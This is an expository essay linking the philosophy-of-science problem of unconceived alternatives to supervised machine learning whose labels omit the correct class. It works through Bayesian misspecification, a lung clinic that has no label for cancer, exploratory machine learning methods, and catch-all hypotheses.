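# Unconceived Alternatives When a Supervisor's Labels Leave Out the Correct Answer

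## What unconceived alternatives are, and how labels can leave out the right answer

In the philosophy of science, an unconceived alternative is a serious rival explanation that nobody has thought of yet, though it fits the evidence about as well as the accepted one. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists accept a theory because it has done better than the rivals they know, and that the history of science gives reason to think there are equally good rivals they do not know. He concluded that people should use today's most fundamental theories without believing them, a position called instrumentalism. His opponents, the scientific realists, hold that the best theories are at least approximately true.

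A similar gap can arise in supervised machine learning, where a person labels each item in a collection, such as each photograph with a species name, and a system learns the pattern connecting items to labels. Sometimes the right answer for an item never appears among the labels, because the labeller has never thought of it or the form does not offer it as an option. Collecting more labels of the same kind will not supply the missing answer. How much of Stanford's argument applies here depends on how the argument works and how strong the objections to it are.

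### Choosing a theory by ruling out its rivals

The worry is older than the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, which Stanford wrote himself, quotes John Stuart Mill on the thousand further hypotheses that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". It also quotes the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who used light as his example. Nineteenth-century physicists had two theories, that light was a stream of fast particles and that it was a wave in a medium. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault built an apparatus to test this and found that light travels faster in air. This result supports the wave theory only if light must be one or the other, and Duhem asked whether it was "forbidden to be anything else at all". Physicists now describe light with quantum mechanics,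 which is neither of the two theories Foucault tested.

The physicists used eliminative inference. They gathered the candidates, ruled out all but one, and accepted the one that remained. People routinely reason this way without trouble. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* (2022) gives the example of a paw print in a garden. In a region without wolves, the shape of the print is enough to conclude that a dog made it. If wolves have moved in and the householder has never thought of that possibility, the same reasoning is unreliable, even when a dog did make the print.

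So, as the philosopher Ruhmkorff (2011) reports in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford requires anyone using this method to be reasonably confident that they have considered "all of the most likely, plausible, or reasonable alternatives" before they start eliminating any.

1. Scientists often, perhaps typically, arrive at their fundamental theories by eliminating rivals.
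2. Elimination is reliable only where they have thought of all the serious candidates.
3. In field after field, past scientists failed to think of serious candidates, including the ones that later displaced their own theories.
4. Today's scientists are therefore probably failing in the same way, and a theory's survival is not enough reason to believe it.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Stanford's cases include the shifts from phlogiston to oxygen in chemistry, from caloric (heat as a substance) to thermodynamics, and from bad air to germs as the cause of disease. He calls the step from that record to the present the "New Induction". Without it, the argument would come close to an earlier point by Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher of science, that choosing the best available explanation may only yield "the best of a bad lot". If someone compares five false theories, however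 carefully, the one they choose will be false. Van Fraassen thought it obvious that good unformulated theories exist. Stanford did not want to assume this, so he looked for evidence in the historical record.

Stanford also limits his doubts to theories about remote domains, where nobody has a good idea of what the possibilities are. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, stresses that this is not general scepticism, since Stanford accepts everyday eliminations such as the paw print and does not object to unobservable things as such. Konstantinou's examples of conclusions open to this doubt include the claims that nothing can travel faster than light and that life on Earth began with self-replicating molecules in a chemical soup.

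Philosophers treat all this as a case of underdetermination, where the evidence leaves more than one answer open. Someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each did not buy six oranges, but may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. For a long time the debate focused on theories that no possible evidence could tell apart. For instance, Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole stands still or drifts at a constant velocity. Stanford thinks such cases prove little, since a sensible Newtonian can decline to say how fast the universe drifts.

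Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, argued that the problem requires only an unknown rival that matches the accepted theory on the evidence in hand, not one that would match it on all possible evidence. The predicament is transient because new evidence may later separate the two theories. It is also recurrent if the winner then has another unknown rival, and the next winner has another after that. Stanford calls this combination "recurrent, transient underdetermination."

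### Three theories of heredity

Stanford's detailed evidence comes from biology, from three attempts within about 25 years to explain why offspring resemble their parents.

In Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, pangenesis, each part of the body sheds minute particles called gemmules. These collect in the reproductive organs, pass to the offspring and develop there into the kind of part they came from. On this account, the parent's features cause the child's. Darwin did not consider that both might have a common cause, hereditary material that shapes the parent's body and is passed on to shape the child's.

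Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, gave more weight to the hereditary material, which he called the stirp. According to Ruhmkorff's summary, he still did not conceive that a hereditary unit might be active or inactive depending on the other units around it, or that the material might direct the building of an organ without becoming the organ itself.

August Weismann tried to explain how one fertilized egg gives rise to muscle, nerve and skin. He supposed that the hereditary material is divided as cells specialize, so that each type of cell gets the portion it needs. He did not conceive of a process that would leave a complete, identical copy in every specialized cell. Muntean (2022), in *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"*, identifies the idea that all three men lacked as gene regulation, in which cells that carry the same genes switch different ones on and off.

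Stanford claims that Darwin never thought of a common cause. If Darwin had thought of one and judged it unlikely, he would have made a mistake in weighing theories, and better evidence could have corrected it. Breeding records and dissections could count for or against gemmules, but not for a hypothesis that nobody was testing, although, as Muntean notes, the data available to Weismann arguably fit modern molecular genetics too.

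### Objections and Stanford's replies

Some realists won't answer the challenge until someone produces a rival explanation. The philosopher Philip Kitcher wrote, "Give us a rival explanation," and said realists would then consider whether it was serious. Stanford answers that a long record of missed rivals is evidence that more exist, even if nobody can name one. He concedes that this evidence is fallible, and the better objections question its quality.

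Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber pointed out that Darwin, Galton and Weismann were three individuals. The scientific community found the alternatives they missed fairly soon afterwards, and today's community is much larger and better connected. Given time, a profession can be good at thinking of alternatives even when its individual members are poor at it.

Stanford has two replies. The first is that the space of serious alternatives seems to have no clear boundary, so no one could know that a finite search had covered it. The second, from his 2015 paper *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, is that professional careers, peer review and very large projects have made science more cautious about unorthodox theories. On his account, modern communities are better than their predecessors at testing ideas but worse at coming up with fundamentally new ones. The second reply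 is more useful because people can check it. But a more conservative profession that is also many times larger might still find more alternatives, in which case the objection would still hold.

Ruhmkorff objects to Stanford's sample. Stanford can draw only on theories that scientists have since discarded, because nobody can point to a missed rival of a theory that is still accepted. And when several theories of one subject follow each other, all but the last will look false today. The historical record therefore fits a short list of alternatives as well as an endless one. Suppose there are only five plausible theories of heredity, and biologists find them one at a time and judge them well once they have them. A historian would see each discarded theory give way to one that nobody had thought of, as Stanford describes, but the fifth theory would be true and no alternatives would be left to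 find.

This is the most damaging objection, since it applies even if all of Stanford's historical claims are true. It does not settle the debate in the realist's favor, though. Ruhmkorff accepts that eliminative inference needs some reason to think that no serious rival is missing, and that realists have not supplied one. A follow-up paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, calls this the main challenge to realism.

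Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, grants the whole argument but denies that it matters much. He finds it obvious that scientists miss alternatives, and asks which parts of a theory will survive when a new one arrives. Successive physicists held very different theories of the electron, but they all believed in its negative charge. Fresnel's equations for the brightness of reflected and refracted light survived after physicists abandoned the ether he believed in. Stanford calls this a pyrrhic victory for realists, because they keep a few parts of a theory but give up trust in the whole. He adds that they can identify the lasting parts only afterwards. Chakravartty proposes a test for identifying them in advance. Realists should believe in those properties that experimenters know well enough to manipulate systematically. The three heredity theories never warranted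 much belief by that test, so they are weak evidence against theories that did.

Nobody needs to rule out every silly hypothesis, so the argument must concern relevant alternatives, but *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* objects that no one has defined "relevant". The paper tries three definitions. If a relevant alternative is one with a real chance of being true, then phlogiston and miasma were never relevant, and each historical sequence contains only one missed rival, the current theory. Much the same follows if present-day scientists decide what was plausible. If the scientists of the time decide, Stanford has to show that eighteenth-century physicists would have taken a quantum theory of light seriously without the later experiments or the mathematics needed to make sense of it. Stanford's own criterion is that an alternative was plausible if later scientists came to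 accept it, which relies on hindsight in the way the paper objects to. The objection does not defeat the argument, but it does mean that a list of superseded theories is not enough. Each case needs its own history, showing that the missed idea was a serious possibility given the evidence available at the time.

### Could a machine search for the missing theories?

If the trouble lies in human imagination, a generative adversarial network might help, as Spelda and Stritecky propose in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?* This technique trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into artificial data, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. The discriminator learns to tell real data from artificial data, while the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator misclassifies, until the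 discriminator can no longer separate the two. At that point, ideally, the generator has captured the range of what could occur, including regions that the observations did not cover. Scientists could look at samples from those regions before they commit to a theory.

Spelda and Stritecky take their examples mostly from cosmology and particle physics. One network produced maps of how matter bends light across a simulated sky. Another generated three-dimensional distributions of cosmic hydrogen about 100,000 times faster than the usual simulations. They acknowledge that generators tend to settle on a narrow range of outputs, a fault known as mode collapse, and that nobody can test complex software on all its possible inputs. Human scientists therefore still have to judge whether a strange sample reflects a real possibility or a badly fitted model.

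A more important difficulty here is that most of these networks learned from simulations that physicists had run on an accepted theory, so their samples show what could happen if that theory is true. A surprising map of the sky may be valuable, but it is not an alternative to the cosmology used to produce the training maps. In the example closest to a new theory, a network generated new members of a class of supersymmetry models, but physicists had already defined that class, and the training material they supplied limited what the network could generate.

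### From theories to labels

Labelling has the same structure. The supervisor is whoever or whatever supplies the labels, such as a person, a panel, a weaker model, an answer key or a set of tests. The student is the model that trains on those labels, and it is usually more capable than the supervisor. The hypothesis space is the set of answers or explanations that a supervisor or student can consider. The label format is the set of responses that the task allows, such as a list of classes, a grade from 0 to 4 or a pass/fail test. An off-list answer is one outside the supervisor's hypothesis space or the label format, and it may be right or wrong.

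Suppose a naturalist labels photographs of bats to train an image classifier, and two of the species look alike and differ only in the pitch of their calls. The labels can leave out the right answer in three ways.

- In a conceptual omission, nobody has realized that there are two species. Every photograph gets the same name, and other naturalists would agree with it. This is Darwin's position, and the only one of the three in which the missing answer is an unconceived alternative in Stanford's sense.
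- In a format omission, the naturalist knows about both species and heard this animal call, but the menu on the screen has one entry for the pair. The knowledge exists and gets lost on the way into the data.
- In a measurement omission, the naturalist knows about both and the menu lists both, but there is only a photograph to go on. Nothing in it could bring the rarer species to mind, so every animal gets the commoner name.

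Each kind of omission needs a different remedy. A longer menu or a comment box quickly fixes a format omission. A measurement omission requires a new instrument, such as a microphone. There is no standard procedure for a conceptual omission, because nobody knows what to add. The kinds also overlap, since a naturalist who has never imagined that pitch could matter will not think of bringing a microphone. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* describes work by Darrell Rowbottom and K. Brad Wray, who extend Stanford's argument from theories to observations, experiments and instruments that nobody has yet conceived.

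All three differ from a labelling error, in which the supervisor considers the right answer but chooses another, as when a naturalist weighs both names and picks the wrong one. Repetition helps with such errors. If three labellers each err one time in ten, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong less than 3% of the time. With an omission, the three labellers all leave out the same answer, so more labels do not help, as the case of a lung clinic will show exactly. Agreement between labellers, a common measure of label quality, can be perfect even though the right answer is missing.

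A student might still do better than its supervisor. Its inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to one generalization over another that fits the labels equally well, includes what it learned in earlier training, which may have covered things the supervisor never knew. It might sort the bats into two groups where the labels have one. Nobody could tell from the labels alone whether the student had found a second species or had only separated the photographs taken at dusk from those taken at night. Checking this requires evidence independent of the supervisor's labels, such as recordings of the bats' calls.

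The objections to Stanford also apply here, some more strongly than others. Chakravartty's point holds up well, because a label can be incomplete and still mostly right, as "bat" is true of both species. Godfrey-Smith's holds when a supervisor lacks a concept, since another with different training may supply it, but adding supervisors doesn't help when they all use the same menu and it omits the right label. Deciding which alternatives are "relevant" is often easier than in physics, because a labelling task usually has a purpose. If the two species need different protection, the distinction between them matters, regardless of what anyone found plausible when the menu was drafted.

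The analogy is weak in other respects. Stanford's underdetermination is transient because scientists keep gathering new kinds of evidence, whereas a labelling project can go on collecting the same kind for years. His argument also relies on a long record of failures in fundamental theory, where the possibilities are hardest to survey. Telling cats from dogs is more like the paw print in the garden, and the history of phlogiston or pangenesis gives no reason to doubt our ability to do it. To conclude that the labels for a particular task probably leave out right answers, we would need a record of how often a new instrument, a longer list of options or a different supervisor revealed an answer that the old labels for that task lacked. The record would also have to include searches that found no missing answer, or it would repeat the bias that Ruhmkorff found in Stanford's sample.

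## A lung clinic with no label for cancer

*Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) describes a community health centre that wants a program to suggest why a patient is coughing and short of breath. Its patients have asthma, pneumonia or lung cancer. The first two are common, and the doctors can recognize both. Lung cancer is uncommon, and diagnosing it requires a CT scanner, which the centre cannot afford. The doctors therefore record each cancer patient as having asthma or pneumonia, so the program learns from records with no label for cancer.

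These doctors have heard of lung cancer but lack the instrument to detect it, so this is a measurement omission. The paper's other example is a new type of aircraft. Operators label its traces as older types until the detector performs so badly that an officer suspects something new is flying. In both examples, the missing class is the one people would most like to find.

Zhang and colleagues hold that developers can't fix this problem with more data or another algorithm, which is what they usually try when a trained model does badly. A short calculation shows why.

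### Why more labels leave the question open

Bayes' rule describes how a learner should revise its beliefs. The learner starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis. It then rescales the results to add up to one. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the data. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that for such a learner, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known". If a program divides all of its prior probability between asthma and pneumonia, no patient's record could lead it to give cancer any probability.

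But adding cancer to the hypotheses does not solve the problem. Suppose the learner starts with a 10% probability that some of its patients have a third disease. It looks at a group of patients with similar records, whom the doctors label with asthma half the time and pneumonia half the time. One explanation is that half of the patients have each disease, but the two look alike at this clinic and the doctors are guessing. Another is that all of them have a third disease and the doctors are guessing. Both explanations give every label a probability of 1/2, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of the third disease stays at 10% however many labels the learner sees.

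The same holds for any mixture. Let s be the share of the group with cancer, and let asthma and pneumonia split the remainder evenly. If the doctors label the cancer patients at random, the chance that a patient's label reads "asthma" is

(1 − s)/2 + s/2 = 1/2

and s has dropped out. Enough labels will show, to any precision, how often these doctors write "asthma" for patients of this kind. They carry no information about s.

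A second opinion helps a little if the doctors can tell asthma from pneumonia by something the records leave out, such as the sound of the chest. Two doctors would then agree about the patients with those diseases and often disagree about the patients with cancer. Labelling everyone twice would show that the doctors are guessing about some patients, but not that there is a third disease, since two doctors who cannot tell asthma from pneumonia would disagree just as often.

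Suppose that one coughing patient in ten has cancer and that the records separate the three diseases perfectly, although nobody knows there are three. If the doctors label the cancer patients by guessing at random, the best possible program will agree with their labels on new patients 95% of the time, because it will match all of the labels for the 90% with known diseases and half of the rest. More data will not close the gap, and somebody may start to wonder why. If the doctors instead call every cancer pneumonia, the program can learn to do the same and agree with them 100% of the time, while it misdiagnoses one patient in ten. The labels have a probability of 1 under both "these patients all have pneumonia" and "these patients have cancer, which the doctors call pneumonia". The likelihood ratio is 1 again, but now there is no disagreement to suggest that anything is wrong.

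Real doctors probably fall somewhere in between, with habits that make one wrong label more likely than the other for a given patient. The more consistent those habits are, the less evidence the labels contain that a disease is missing. If a clinic trained its staff to label more uniformly, its data would look better, but the missing disease would be harder to notice.

### Growing certain of something false

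In these examples, the labels don't change the learner's opinion about cancer. Labels can also make a learner that considers only false hypotheses confident in one of them.

Suppose doctors label patients in a group "asthma" at a true rate of 0.5, and a learner considers only two rates, 0.3 and 0.8. It sees 100 labels, 50 "asthma" and 50 not. A rate of 0.3 gives that sequence a probability of 0.3^50 × 0.7^50, or 0.21^50. A rate of 0.8 gives it 0.8^50 × 0.2^50, or 0.16^50. The ratio is (0.21/0.16)^50, about 800,000 to 1 in favour of 0.3. A learner that began with the two rates equally likely is now more than 99.999% sure of a wrong rate. With the same even split, the odds would be about 4 to 1 after ten labels and about 650 billion to 1 after 200.

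Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens in general when none of the hypotheses is true. The result uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a hypothesis is from the truth. To calculate it, one divides the true probability of each possible observation by the probability the hypothesis gives it, takes the logarithm, and averages over the observations, weighting each by its true probability. The divergence is zero for a true hypothesis and positive for any other. In the example, it is about 0.087 for the rate 0.3 and about 0.223 for the rate 0.8.

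Berk showed that as data accumulate, the learner's belief becomes confined to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence, a set he called the asymptotic carrier. Gelman and Shalizi give an approximate formula for how fast the other hypotheses lose probability. After n observations, the probability of a hypothesis with divergence d is roughly its prior probability times exp(−n(d − d*)), where d* is the smallest divergence available. With 100 labels and a gap of 0.136 between d and d*, that factor is about one in 800,000, as before. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version of Berk's result for much richer models, including ones that fit curves of no fixed form, so a large hypothesis space does not protect the learner if the truth lies outside it.

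The carrier may contain several hypotheses, in which case the learner may never settle on one. Suppose it considers the rates 0.3 and 0.7, which are equally far from the true rate of 0.5. Each label multiplies the odds by 7/3 in favor of one rate or the other. A split of 55 to 45, which is common for a fair coin, gives odds of about 4,800 to 1 for one rate, and the reverse split gives the same odds for the other. Two clinics with the same kind of patients could therefore each be nearly certain of contradictory conclusions. A single clinic that kept counting could go on switching between the two rates forever, nearly certain each time.

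The learner finds the closest hypothesis available, but "closest" refers to the probability of the data. Gelman and Shalizi point out that this hypothesis may still be far off on the quantity a scientist cares about. It may not even make the best predictions. A strictly Bayesian learner also doesn't anticipate this failure. Doob proved that it will converge on the truth with probability one if the truth is among its hypotheses. When the truth is missing, the learner still assigns a probability of zero to the data that would mislead it.

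Classifiers are usually trained by penalizing a low probability on the recorded label. This minimizes the same divergence, even though most classifiers do not apply Bayes' rule. With enough data, a classifier trained this way approaches the best available match to what the doctors wrote down.

Gelman and Shalizi recommend checking a fitted model as well as comparing it with its rivals. An analyst simulates data from the model and checks whether they resemble the real data. In their work on American voting surveys, their first model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state, and graphs showed that it did not fit. Letting the effect vary revealed a larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They did not need the better model to see that the first one was failing, just as physicists around 1900 could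 see that Newton's physics had problems before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

This check would catch the learner that was sure the rate of "asthma" labels was 0.3. At that rate, only about 2 in 100,000 sets of 100 labels would include 50 or more "asthma" labels. But the check would not find the hidden cancers, because the model with two diseases that look alike predicts an even split, and the labels split evenly. That model fits every label the clinic could collect, so the clinic has to measure something else to find the cancers.

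### How exploratory machine learning finds a missing class

Zhang and colleagues call their approach exploratory machine learning. Zhao, Zhang and Zhou presented a revised version under the same title at the 2021 AAAI conference. If a model still performs badly after its developers try more data and other algorithms, they should suspect a hidden class and pay for new measurements.

A simpler idea is to treat every uncertain case as a possible new class. *Exploratory Learning* (Dalvi, Cohen and Callan, 2013) did something like this for documents and noun phrases. A program was given examples of only some of the classes, for instance 6 of 20, and sorted the unlabelled items. It opened a new class for an item when the existing classes seemed about equally likely, which under one rule meant that the highest probability was less than twice the lowest. It kept the new classes only if they improved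 the fit to the data by more than a penalty for the added complexity. The program became better at identifying members of the classes it had examples for, because it no longer forced items from other classes into them.

At the clinic, though, every patient already has a label, and the program may be uncertain about a patient for two reasons. The right disease may be missing from the list, or the patient may have ordinary asthma that looks like pneumonia in the records. The program cannot tell these cases apart with the information it has. Zhao and colleagues therefore use uncertainty only to decide whom to examine further, in three steps.

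**Rejection.** The program trains a classifier that may decline to answer. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct one, and θ for declining, where the developer sets θ between 0 and 0.5. If θ is 0.2, answering is worthwhile only when the program's confidence is at least 80%. The program sets aside all other patients as suspicious.

In feature exploration, the developer supplies a list of candidate features, such as a CT scan or a blood test, whose values are unknown until someone pays for them. Each payment buys the value of one feature for one patient. The program scores a feature by retraining the rejecting classifier on the patients for whom it was bought and measuring how low the loss gets.

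The program uses a procedure called median elimination, because dividing the budget evenly would waste much of it on useless features. With eight candidates and a budget of 240 purchases, the procedure would run in three rounds of 80. In the first round it buys each feature for 10 patients and drops the worse half. It then buys the remaining four for 20 patients each and drops two, and finally buys the last two for 40 patients each. The winning feature is measured in 70 patients in total, compared with 30 under an even division.

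**Cascade.** The program retrains on the patients who have the winning feature and keeps the old model. The old model classifies each new patient if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise the patient goes to the retrained model, which classifies the patient if its own confidence is high enough. In principle, more layers could follow until a person looks at the remaining cases and sees that they belong together. Zhao and colleagues built two layers and counted the remaining patients as the hidden class.

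They also prove an upper bound on how far the model's loss exceeds the best achievable. If the best feature were known in advance, the bound would shrink in proportion to 1/√B as the budget B grows, apart from a fixed term for the limits of the model type. If the best of K candidate features is unknown, dividing the budget evenly among them gives √(K/B) instead. With nine candidate tests, the bound is therefore about three times as large as it would be if the best test were known.

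The method has a gap because it calculates loss from the labels that the doctors recorded, which are the only ones the clinic has. Suppose 100 patients have records that look alike: 40 have asthma, 40 have pneumonia and 20 have cancer, and their labels split evenly between asthma and pneumonia. With θ at 0.2, the program declines to answer for all of them, for a total loss of 20. A test that detects cancer perfectly but does nothing else would look worthless. The labels would still split evenly both among the cancer patients and among the other 80, so the loss would stay at 20. A test that told asthma from pneumonia and gave a middling result for cancer would cut the loss to 4. The method finds a hidden class when the feature that reveals it also helps tell the known classes apart. A CT scan does show pneumonia, so the clinic example still works, but a more specialized cancer test might never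 get past the first round.

If the doctors always label cancer as pneumonia, the method may not start, because the program is confident and sets nobody aside. Even if someone bought a scanner, the program would learn from the recorded labels that a tumour on the scan is a reliable sign of pneumonia.

### Experiments with digits and joggers

Zhao and colleagues tested the method by hiding classes they knew about. Their main data set has 2,000 handwritten digits, each described in six ways, ranging from 216 detailed profile measurements to 6 crude shape measurements. They grouped the digits into three classes of three numerals each, hid one class by randomly giving its members the labels of the other two, and trained on 600 digits. Each description in turn served as the starting information, with the other five available to buy. A 30% budget covers 30% of the cost of buying every candidate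 for every training digit. An answer counted as correct if it named the right known class or put a hidden digit in the hidden class.

| Starting description | No purchases | 10% budget | 20% budget | 30% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile correlations | 93.4% | 92.4% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| Pixel averages | 92.2% | 90.6% | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| Karhunen-Loève coefficients | 86.9% | 85.9% | 86.5% | 88.2% |
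| Zernike moments | 73.8% | 76.2% | 81.7% | 86.3% |
| Fourier coefficients | 68.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89.4% |
| Shape measurements | 57.5% | 71.1% | 79.8% | 87.0% |

With the poorest starting description, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 87.0%. With the best there was no gain, and even a slight loss.

Part of the large gain came from better information, which the comparison model could not buy. A variant that divided its budget evenly is a better test of the method itself. It reached 78.3% from the poorest description, so choosing purchases by median elimination added almost nine points. Without the cascade, a program that began with the best description and a 10% budget fell to 71.8%, because it relied on a new model trained on too few digits.

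The top row is the most interesting for the argument about labels. About a third of the digits belonged to the hidden class, so a program that always answered could score at most about 67%. The ordinary classifier, with an option to decline and no new measurements, scored 93.4%. It must have put most of the hidden digits in a group of their own, although none of the labels was for that group.

The classifier could do this because of how the experiment hid the digits. Good measurements separated the hidden digits from the others, and random labeling made them the only region where the labels split evenly. The labels didn't show that a third class caused the split. The scoring rule counted declined cases as the hidden class, which was nearly always right in this data set. If the researchers had given all the hidden digits the same wrong label, the classifier could have learned that label with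 confidence, and the score could not have exceeded 67%.

The numbers are also somewhat inflated because Zhao and colleagues chose θ using labels that a clinic with no cancer labels would not have. They picked the value, for both the comparison model and the retrained one, that gave the best accuracy on the test data, where the hidden class carried its true label.

Another experiment used recordings from people wearing nine motion sensors on different parts of the body. The activities were walking, running and jogging, but the training data randomly labelled jogging as either walking or running. The program started with one sensor and could request readings from the other eight. It was more accurate than the comparison methods. For eight of the nine starting sensors, it chose one of the two most useful additions. For the ninth, it chose a sensor that gave 91.8% accuracy, while the best choice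 gave 93.6%.

Jogging is a more realistic hidden class than three arbitrary numerals, because it falls between walking and running, and an observer with one poor sensor might well confuse it with either. But the wrong labels were again assigned at random. An observer who had no word for jogging would more likely call slow joggers walkers and fast ones runners, which would remove much of the uncertainty that triggers the method.

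### What the developer has to supply

The program chooses among candidate features, but a person has to list them. A clinic can list a CT scan because CT scanners exist and doctors know their use. The method therefore suits a measurement omission much better than a conceptual one, where nobody has a reason to think of the right instrument. Someone must also examine the patients the program could not classify and recognize a disease, since a badly calibrated machine or a ward with unusual records could also produce such a group.

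The method also assumes that confident predictions are right. Zhao and colleagues say this is necessary because confident errors would be intractable here without someone who could give true labels from inadequate information. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues do look for confident errors, and they assume such a person is available. In their example, a program trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats learns to tell them apart by colour, then confidently labels a white dog a cat. Their method groups similar items that received similar confidence scores. An expert, called an oracle, gives the true labels of a few items from each group, and the method then samples more often from the groups where errors turn up. This works for white dogs because anyone can see that they are dogs. At the clinic, the available experts are the doctors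 who wrote the labels, and they would give the same answers again, so the oracle would have to be a hospital with a scanner.

Zhang and colleagues left confident errors caused by missing measurements to future work, as did the 2021 version. Zhao, Shan and colleagues (2024) published a journal version of the method in *Artificial Intelligence*. Other researchers have worked on a related problem, in which the training labels are correct and a new class appears later.

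*Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (2026) describes a system that detects faults in ultrasonic welding. The classifier's final output can only be one of the known faults, so the system uses an earlier layer of the network, where a new kind of fault can still look different from the old ones. *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification* (2026) describes a drone classifier that was good at grouping new drones by type but not at detecting that they were new. Its developers left two types of drone out of the training data. The system scored 0.92 at grouping the new drones, on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, while a simpler generative network scored 0.07. At telling unknown drones from known ones, the system scored 0.49 and the simpler network scored 0.63, where a coin toss would score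 0.5.

Neither system would find the cancers. Both flag items unlike anything in the training data, and the clinic's training data already contains many cancer patients labeled with other diseases. The next cancer patient would look like a familiar case of pneumonia to a novelty detector.

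## Making room for an answer that is not on the list

The clinic's doctors could give lung cancer some probability because they know the disease exists, but they cannot do the same for a disease that nobody has described. They can only admit that the answer may be something they have not thought of. Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about what this admission can contribute to a calculation.

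### Reserving probability for the unknown

The catch-all hypothesis is that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Adding it makes any list complete by definition, which answers a difficulty that the statistician G.A. Barnard raised in remarks published in 1962 and reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Probabilities add up to one only over a complete list of possibilities, and Barnard thought it "just not true that we ever can enumerate all possible hypotheses".

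The philosopher Abner Shimony wanted scientists to reserve a good deal of probability for the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the named theories is right. As Salmon (1990) explains in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Shimony argued from experience that serious scientists are sometimes right, so their hypotheses should start with some probability. But science is hard, and the right theory has often been one that nobody had conceived, so the named theories should start fairly low. According to Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Shimony advised against giving the catch-all an exact number.

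Salmon saw a worse problem in the likelihood, which Bayes' rule also needs. For a known disease, doctors might know the likelihood from experience, for example that 90% of patients who have the disease show a certain shadow on their X-rays. But the catch-all covers every idea nobody has had yet. Some of those ideas would make the evidence certain and others would make it nearly impossible, and nobody knows how to average over them. Salmon called this likelihood "totally intractable", because estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science.

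An example from Wenmackers and Romeijn shows how much depends on the missing number. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. The inspector assumes that a careful kitchen infects 1% of its dishes and a careless one 20%. All five tests come back positive. The probability of that result is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2^5, or one in 3,125, for a careless one.

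Suppose the inspector had reserved 10% for the catch-all and split the rest evenly. If five positives are certain under the catch-all, its probability rises to 99.9%. If five positives have a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the catch-all, its probability falls to 0.7%. The test results don't help the inspector choose between these two assumptions.

Salmon's way out was to compare only named hypotheses. If A and B are two hypotheses and E is the evidence, dividing Bayes' rule for A by Bayes' rule for B cancels every term that involves the catch-all:

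P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

With equal priors, the careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as the careful one, whatever else might be true. But the ratio can't show that both hypotheses are poor. Salmon gives an example from 1831, when the physicist David Brewster drew attention to dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases. Neither the wave theory nor the particle theory of light could explain them. Comparing the two theories would still have favored one, although the explanation eventually came from the physics that replaced both.

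### Adding a hypothesis after the evidence is in

Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the catch-all but use symbols instead of numbers for its prior and likelihood. Their "open-minded" Bayesian writes τ for the prior, an unspecified number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the prior of every named hypothesis by 1 − τ so that the priors still sum to one. The unknowns cancel whenever the learner compares two named hypotheses, as they do in Salmon's approach.

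The catch-all becomes useful when somebody has a new idea. Five positives were improbable even for a careless kitchen, so the inspector wonders whether the test strips were contaminated, which would make every test come back positive. The inspector takes part of τ as the prior of this new hypothesis and leaves the rest to a smaller catch-all. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off". The inspector chooses the prior after seeing the results, but then applies Bayes' rule as if the hypothesis had been on the list from the start.

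The table shows the update, with equal priors for the named hypotheses and the catch-all set aside.

| Hypothesis | Probability of five positives | Belief with two hypotheses | Belief with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 0.0000000001 | 0.00003% | 0.00000001% |
| Careless kitchen | 0.00032 | 99.99997% | 0.032% |
| Contaminated strips | 1 | – | 99.968% |

The new hypothesis ends up 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen, without the inspector ordering another dish. The careless kitchen is still 3.2 million times as probable as the careful one. The first ratio depends on the equal priors, though. If the inspector gives contaminated strips a prior of 1%, they end up only about 63 times as probable as the careless kitchen. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the careless kitchen remains the most probable explanation.

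Earman worried that each new theory would get a smaller share of the catch-all's probability, until later theories had no real chance. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that this cannot happen while τ has no definite value. They accept that all their probabilities are therefore conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses currently named. Their model does not cover the decision to look for a new hypothesis, although they note that it will typically follow evidence that was improbable under all the old ones.

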